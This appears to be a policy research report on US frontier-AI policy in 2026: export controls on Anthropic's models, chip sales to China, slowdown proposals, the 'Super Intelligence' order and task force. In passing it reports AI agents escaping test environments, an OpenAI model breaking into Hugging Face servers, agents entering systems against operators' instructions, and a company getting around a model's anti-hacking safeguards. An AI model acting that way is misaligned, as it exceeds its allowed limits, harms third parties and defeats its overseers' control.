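The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it require one company to get an export license for something that did not need one before. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment, and the department had mostly used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence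 services of countries such as China and Russia.

The government acted because another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then a former official, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Kessler later testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it because such letters do not require a review. The evaluation is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

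Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman explained that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* quotes the company as calling this the "net effect" of the order. One American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

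On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and allowed access for foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. DW reported that Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

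### How far the order reached

The government did not publish the first letter, and descriptions of it vary. Chris McGuire, a policy analyst interviewed by ChinaTalk, could say only that the letter regulated exports of the models or remote access to them "one way or another".

| Source | What the order covered |
|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Any use of the two models |
| Newsday | Use by foreign nationals |
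| Arab News, relaying Axios | Access from anywhere outside the United States, and by all foreign persons inside it |
| Anthropic, quoted by Rozenshtein | All access by foreign nationals, including its own employees |
| Mayer Brown | Any export or transfer without a license, including remote access by a foreign person anywhere |

Mayer Brown's account is the most detailed and agrees closely with Anthropic's. By that account, the order did not bar Americans from using the models, and the Examiner was describing the order's effect. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* treats the complete shutdown as Anthropic's own response to the letter and notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic had no obvious way to keep serving Americans that evening without breaking the order.

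The Commerce Department treated remote use of the models as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite position on cloud software, and the House had passed a bill in January to give it that power. An order covering only the model weights would have been easier to defend in court and would hardly have affected customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Biden's chip-export rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it. Without that category, officials had to improvise a control.

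### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

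Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the episode as evidence that the restrictions were becoming industry-wide policy. It had been reasonable to suspect that they were aimed only at Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that officials were targeting a company the Pentagon had already labeled a supply chain risk, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June 12 letter. OpenAI and Anthropic were still treated differently, as OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

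### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He had made the full argument that summer in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use them. He considered OpenAI's consent voluntary "in name only" because the company had agreed to limit its release two weeks after watching what happened to Anthropic.

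Kessler gave this argument its best support when a congressman asked him what would make the next lab come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The argument also has supporters on the right, where the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same case in June.

A White House official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says that the government does not approve companies' releases. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the order's disclaimer as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but adds that the tests would be a good foundation for one. A lawyer writing in Just Security argues that Trump could not have created mandatory licensing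 by executive order without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

These replies address what the order authorizes, but Conner's argument is about what companies can safely refuse. Lutnick used export law, not Order 14409, to force Anthropic's models off the market, and he lifted the controls within three weeks, which gave the courts little time to rule. A better reply is that the public evidence covers two companies and short delays, and officials are not known to have blocked any model permanently. Conner is probably right about the strongest models from the leading labs, because releasing one against the government's wishes now carries a serious risk of another letter. But a true licensing system would also have published standards and a way to appeal.

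The administration has kept those standards secret. On August 3, an official said that the framework was complete, and that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Five senators wrote to the administration the same day, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right later asked for the framework to be published.

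Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarianism, requested the records in August and sued on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter on October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages), including the seven-page framework. Officials now argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also withheld a draft executive order from May, the only record they said covered the program's legal authority.

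This secrecy limits what anyone can conclude. The framework could contain reporting duties or capability targets that would support delegated pursuit. It is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to be a detailed plan for building AGI, but it could still give the government important rights.

### Three kinds of control

On the control test, the June events are the clearest case of the government overriding a frontier lab's decision about a new model. But the government can stop a release without directing the lab's research or having a claim on the results.

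| Power | Public evidence | Exercised? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or delay a release | Anthropic's two models withdrawn, GPT-5.6 limited, early partners cleared | Yes |
| Direct research | No known order to train, or not to train, a particular model | No |
| Claim the result | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer agrees | Only slightly |

Early access benefits the government. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a month with a hacking model that nobody else has could be valuable to it. But the order protects the developer's intellectual property and gives the government no ownership, share of the revenue or permanent right to use the model. The lab also decides when to offer access. A government that had hired the labs to build AGI would normally ask for more.

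### Delaying release and leaving training alone

A government that wanted private labs to build AGI might act much as this one did. It would let them train as fast as they could, inspect each model before outsiders got it and keep the best ones away from China. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order and the export controls as part of a wider shift toward treating access to frontier AI as a matter of national security. Delaying a release costs a lab some revenue but doesn't stop researchers from working on the next model.

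Ordinary security policy explains the same pattern with fewer assumptions. Officials feared that outsiders would use the models to break into computer systems. Restricting access was enough to prevent this, so officials did not need to interfere with training. They would have had the same reason to restrict a powerful hacking tool that had nothing to do with AGI.

The treatment of Anthropic's foreign employees favors the security explanation. The first letter barred them, including researchers who might have fixed the problem, from the company's best models. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American labs to secure the foreign talent they depend on. A government relying on the labs to reach AGI would have tried to protect their researchers from the start, but Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only after two weeks. Officials in a hurry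 may have overlooked them at first, but that would still suggest that the pace of research was not their top priority.

In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed using the Defense Production Act to survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. The survey would have helped officials follow progress toward AGI, since a lab that built AGI might well use it internally for months before selling it. There is no public sign that the administration adopted the proposal, and Trump had already scrapped Biden's requirement that labs report large training runs.

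A desire for dominance in AI as a whole explains the episode at least as well as security policy does. The regulation behind the June 12 letter concerns rival countries' military intelligence, and a government focused on rivals can accept a delay at home if it keeps a weapon from them. RANE's analysts thought the restrictions could backfire by slowing American companies and helping Chinese competitors sell their models. Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, which suggests they saw that risk too.

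An incident in July weakened the security argument for leaving training alone. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came before any release, so a review that starts when a lab is ready to share its model could have come too late. The framework, dated July 31, is secret, so it is impossible to tell whether it covers internal testing. If it does not, officials may have been protecting the pace of research, or they may simply have disliked regulation. The second explanation fits the voluntary accord that Trump reached with the labs in September, which left the labs largely to police themselves.

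## Selling advanced chips to China

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. By mid-July it was letting Nvidia deliver advanced chips to China, where labs could use them to train their own models.

Chip exports are a hard case for the priority test because officials could not avoid a trade-off. Nvidia makes most of the best chips for training frontier models. A government that expected AGI soon and wanted it first would probably keep those chips from its main rival, even at Nvidia's expense. Selling them could also hurt American labs, because supply is short and chips made for China use memory that could go into chips for those labs. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), factories and makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, have struggled to keep up with demand.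 But refusing to sell would cost Nvidia revenue and deprive Trump of something to offer in trade talks.

### From the H20 to the H200

Since 2022, the United States has required licenses to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20 as well. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes this move as leverage in the US-China tariff dispute.

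Officials reversed course in July and told Nvidia that they would grant the licenses. On August 11, 2025, Trump confirmed that in return for the licenses, Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its competitor AMD would do the same for a similar chip, the MI308. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October.

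Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. He said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not the Blackwell generation, then Nvidia's most advanced. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell, but it has nearly seven times the raw computing power of the H20.

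A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case review of license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, screen buyers, and have an American laboratory test the chips. They could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they had sold in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia routed the chips through the United States and the government collected its 25% as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

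Deliveries took more than half a year to start. In mid-July Kessler, the department's export-control chief, said they had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin. In late August Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. But in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there.

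On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned days earlier, partly over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month. The government had not withdrawn its approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026), so the decision to end the sales was Nvidia's rather than Washington's.

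### How many chips make a frontier cluster

The $2.4 billion China spent was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported that quarter. But a lab needs only one large cluster to train a frontier model, so the number of chips China buys matters more than its share of Nvidia's revenue.

If all the revenue came from H200s at $30,000 each, Chinese customers would have bought 80,000 chips in three months. A single cluster of those chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second (about 40% of its theoretical maximum), would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law in about 36 days.

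The largest training runs of late 2026 are probably well past that threshold. A lab that wanted to perform 10^27 operations in 90 days would need:

10^27 ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 320,000 chips

At the same price, these would cost $9.6 billion, which equals four quarters of sales at the rate Nvidia reached just before it stopped selling. On these assumptions, a year of licensed exports would have given China enough chips for one frontier cluster.

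The example probably overstates what any Chinese lab gained. Some of the revenue may have come from weaker Hopper chips or other equipment, and the several companies that shared the purchases would have used many of the chips to serve customers rather than train models. But the example omits smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips, which a lab could add to its H200s.

### The case for keeping China dependent

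The administration mainly argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, takes time and money. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the United States would not sell them even its third-best chip. David Sacks argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. The Action Plan had used the same reasoning about ecosystems, but mostly for allies rather than rivals.

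A second argument was that the revenue would help pay for American research. Huang combined the two when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

Critics replied that the computing power mattered more than the customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2025 that without exports or smuggling, the United States would add at least 21 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. The institute found that heavy sales of the H200 could cut that ratio to less than seven, or to near parity under its most pessimistic assumptions. Nvidia's actual sales were far below the level needed for parity. The estimate is still a fair criticism of the policy Trump announced, because nobody knew in December 2025 how few chips China would receive.

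Nvidia's accounts make the research argument look weak. The company's operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could have lost every sale in China without cutting research. Huang's supporters could reply that the potential market is much larger, about $50 billion a year by his estimate. But at $30,000 a chip, $50 billion would buy about 1.7 million H200s, enough for five clusters like the one above.

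The dependence argument has a similar problem, because selling China enough chips to make its developers depend on Nvidia would also give its labs a great deal of compute. Smaller sales would add little compute but give developers little reason to stay with Nvidia. Beijing may also limit the dependence, as it did with the H20, by letting companies buy what they urgently need while pushing them toward Huawei.

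Chinese dependence on American chips would benefit the United States slowly, as developers spend years writing software for those chips and Huawei loses revenue. That could be valuable in 2035, but it would not help much if the country that reached AGI in 2028 gained a decisive advantage. An official who found the dependence argument convincing was therefore probably expecting a long competition. The United States could instead sell now and cut China off shortly before AGI, but it would have to know when AGI was coming, and the chips already delivered would keep working.

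### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another place under a US arms embargo.

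The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the limit. At the rate in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule thus allows ordinary business use but not training a frontier model, and operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centers.

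Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal may explain why the rule appeared that week, but it can hardly be the only reason for it. The House had voted in January to let the Commerce Department control remote access, and the law firm Wiley Rein described the rule as "long-awaited" in a client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

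### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress was preparing to go further. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that Beijing objected that month to plans to include three such measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

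On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what the three bills would do.

| Bill | Main provisions |
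|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allies 150 days to match the controls |

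As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. The ban on Blackwell would mostly write into law a limit Trump had already kept. The 30-day review would affect the administration's policy more directly, because Congress could use it to stop sales of the H200.

Scott opened a hearing with Huang the same day and warned that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His remarks directly answered the argument for selling and came closer to describing a race for AGI than most of what the administration had said. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, explained the sales in financial terms, saying that Huang and his "friends in the Trump administration"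 stood to make a lot of money from them.

Huang told the committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had obeyed the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reported that, by Huang's account, Trump called him twice during his brief absence from the company, and Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

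### What the chip decisions say about priorities

The government chose a middle course between banning all chip sales and allowing them all. It withheld Blackwell, which protected much of the American lead, and the Wilson Center found in August that the administration had not yet made major revisions to Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But the government also allowed sales of the H200, which is good enough to train frontier models, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. It is strange for a government racing to AGI to let its rival buy the compute it most needed in return for revenue that was trivial next to the federal budget.

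The fight over the Gain AI Act of 2025 was an earlier and more direct test of this priority. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Faisal recounts that Nvidia lobbied to remove it from that year's defense bill and that the White House backed the company. A government counting on American labs to reach AGI would have had good reason to support the act. The January rule later required sellers to show that American customers had enough chips, so officials did not ignore the labs' needs. But they preferred a condition they could administer themselves to a legal right for American buyers.

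All these decisions are consistent with wanting the world to run on American technology, or with using chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks. Delegated pursuit of AGI remains possible only in a weaker form. Officials who doubted that AGI was imminent, as several said they did in 2025, could still have wanted it eventually and seen little harm in selling older chips in the meantime. Others may have believed that denying Huawei customers was the best way to stay ahead in a long race. The sales don't rule out either belief, but they are strong evidence against the idea that officials expected AGI within a few years and made winning that race their priority.

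The November rule moves policy somewhat closer to what an AGI race would require. It aims to deny China the use of compute, not just shipments of chips, and imposes costs on American suppliers and friendly countries to do so. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This may mean that officials outside Commerce, which had licensed the sales, now had more say.

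The stated purpose had changed much less. BIS said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions, and repeated the commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The rule also formally removed Biden's export-control category for model weights, which a government trying to keep rivals from reaching AGI would have had reason to keep. A Chinese company could no longer freely rent the equivalent of 1,000 H200s in Malaysia, but it could still ask Washington to approve the sale of that many for use in China.

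## The Super Intelligence order and the refusal to slow down, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, while Nvidia was selling licensed chips to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down and proposed three steps to give people more time to manage its risks. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the proposal immediately, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed it, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), so the heads of four of the five main American frontier labs now supported a slowdown.

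Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic safety researcher, had just warned that AI could cause human extinction. In the preceding weeks, AI agents had reportedly entered external computer systems against their operators' instructions.

The labs could have slowed down without permission, but a lab that does so alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. Each may therefore want a slower race and still refuse to go first. A rule binding them all would solve this, and the government is the obvious body to impose one.

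If the labs are agents pursuing AGI for the government, their open request for a slower schedule was unusual, because principals normally worry that an agent will shirk in secret. The government had to show in its response whether it cared about the pace.

### Trump's answers

Trump replied on Truth Social two days later. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he wrote, adding that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies and had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". He presumably meant the Pentagon dispute or the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

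Trump was willing to stop a particular company from doing a particular thing, but he rejected a general slowdown that the companies themselves had proposed. His slogan does not specify what a country would have to build to win.

About a week later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and proposed "super intelligence" instead. He was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington that week, and Reuters had reported that lower-level U.S. and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI risks in mid-September. But by October 2, Trump was rejecting calls for joint safety work despite progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

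Distrust of China is probably enough to explain the refusal. A government that only wanted to stay ahead might have welcomed a deal that slowed both countries and preserved the American lead, but it would have needed a way to check that China was complying. Joint safety work, such as comparing ways of testing models or warning each other about accidents, also does not require either country's labs to slow down. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence about the government's position on pace than Trump's answer to Amodei.

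### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, this time proposing legislation. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government would be able to block risky training. After producing a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

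The waiting period targets the stage when progress could speed up most, when AI does a growing share of AI research. A lab that produced a much stronger model every six months would go without the new model for 120 to 180 days a year, although its researchers could keep using the previous one.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, and had made much the same charge against Anthropic in August. The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some basis, because a wait that applied equally to every frontier lab would tend to preserve their current ranking, which suits whichever company is ahead. But Amodei was also offering the government the power to block training, nine months after the Pentagon had blacklisted his company and five months after the Commerce Department had forced its best models off the market.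 A company trying to capture its regulator would probably not start by giving more power to a government that had recently acted against it.

The proposal also bears on the control test. Evaluators inside the labs would let officials see how capable the unreleased models were and how quickly they were improving. A principal usually has to press an agent for this information, but here an agent was volunteering it. If officials were counting on the labs to deliver AGI, they had good reason to accept the evaluators even if they opposed the waiting period. Sacks instead dismissed the plan. But he was only one adviser, and the administration had had just a few days to consider it.

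Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. No official seems to have publicly urged Anthropic to start sooner. This is weak evidence against delegated pursuit. A government in a hurry for AGI would dislike any delay, but this one was short and the other labs were still training.

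### What Order 14434 changed

Trump's most visible action in these months was to rename artificial intelligence. On September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to a lawyer's analysis for a privacy professionals' association (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

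The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence. Congress enacted that definition in January 2021, and it covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes spam filters and banks' credit-scoring models. Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance used the same definition, according to the Federal Register text, so the new order did not change which technology federal policy addresses.

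The White House justified the new name by saying that frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and, as they improve, increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This is a more confident view of AI's future than Trump's advisers had expressed in August 2025. But the same passage describes AI that amplifies human ingenuity and helps Americans achieve more in science and medicine. It does not describe machines that outperform people at most work, and the White House then applied the name to spam filters as well.

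The way Trump chose the name also suggests that he wanted a flattering term and was not setting a technical goal. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation. Of the two terms, only "superintelligence" has a specific meaning that researchers have used for decades.

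The legal definition of Super Intelligence that the order calls for could still matter a good deal. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose one and say whether to change the references to AI in existing statutes. He may have submitted his proposal privately, but there was no public sign of it by December 6, when Giella was still giving the old definition as the one in force. The order will have changed only the vocabulary if Kratsios keeps the current wording, but a definition based on capability, such as systems that surpass experts in most fields, would give federal law its first category close to what the labs are trying to build.

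Congress would have to pass any new definition, and Democrats will control both houses from January. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not use the term for AI in general. He would reserve it for a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

### The new name in use

In October, the State Department told its staff to use the new term, "super intelligence", in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The Department of Justice (2026) used the term in guidance for companies in December. Giella found that agencies had mostly complied, although several mixed the old and new terms.

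| Where the term appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" | Supply chains for AI. Further down, the page uses "AI" four times |
| Energy Department awards under the Genesis Mission, to advance "Super Intelligence for science" | Research tools, including a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for problems underground |
| A Justice Department official's support for the "adoption of Super Intelligence by corporations big and small" | Businesses using AI products |

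Officials now have to use the term "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI, so it appears throughout these documents. Searching them for a stated aim would therefore wrongly suggest that much of the government was pursuing superintelligence, a more ambitious goal than AGI. If an agency would use the term 95% of the time whether or not the government wanted AGI, a reader who started at even odds that it did should still be at even odds after finding the term in a document.

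The stated-aim test can still work if the reader replaces "Super Intelligence" with "AI", the earlier term. In October, for example, Trump wrote that a new task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Read this way, the aim is the same as that of the 2025 Action Plan. The word "continues" also shows that he meant AI, because no country can continue to lead in a technology that does not exist yet.

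The renaming has also made the opposite mistake easier, because if the government did adopt superintelligence as a goal, the change might be hard to notice in its documents. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon, by which he meant systems far more capable than humans in every field. A federal official who shares his view now has no separate official word for such systems.

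Federal agencies' new definition of "Super Intelligence" creates a similar problem for opponents of the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, but under that definition a ban would cover spam filters. The day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom avoided this confusion in California by ordering state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence."

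Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Giella reports that on December 4 he said the new term was more accurate, then added that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for some care. This was one of his few hints in these months that a system might become too capable, and he did not say what being careful would involve.

### The voluntary accord

Trump announced an agreement with the industry on the same day as the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) makes clear that the two are separate documents, although some coverage treated them as one. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed the agreement, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but declined to sign.

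The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the Justice Department later cited it in a memo on the internal controls companies should have to ensure that their AI works as planned and that they find and fix problems quickly. This advice is sensible, but it applies to any company that uses AI, not just frontier labs.

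Seventeen days earlier, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed the idea. The document nonetheless leaves the pace to them. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Officials have a better argument for self-policing than the accord's text suggests. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that some of them think outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells a board that a model is dangerous and the company then assures investors that it is safe, the company could face lawsuits or prosecution. That would give the labs a reason to listen to their auditors. But securities law,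 which protects investors from being misled, does not stop a company from disclosing a danger and carrying on, and it does nothing about the race that the labs had complained of.

A company could refuse to sign without being careless. Two weeks before the meeting, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown.

On the control test, the accord is weaker than the review of new models that officials set up that summer. The government gained no right to inspect training, no reports on progress and no claim on what the labs build. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest suppliers of computing power, could decline without any publicly known penalty.

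### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton is also the new AI czar. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026). Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

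The members have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. This is a surprisingly basic assignment if the government has had an AGI strategy for almost two years. The force has no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project had wanted a steering committee for AGI with a computing cluster, loans and a general in charge. Trump's force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Kupor planned to begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, most of which use AI rather than develop it.

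The members disagree about how much to restrain the labs. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary review of new models, which by October also covered Google. Sacks and Michael worried that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among frontier companies. Ferguson was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that had escaped their testing environments.

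Both camps argued about safety and competition. Curi does not describe anyone in either camp arguing for or against building AGI, the question that officials running an AGI strategy would have had to settle first. It may have come up in private.

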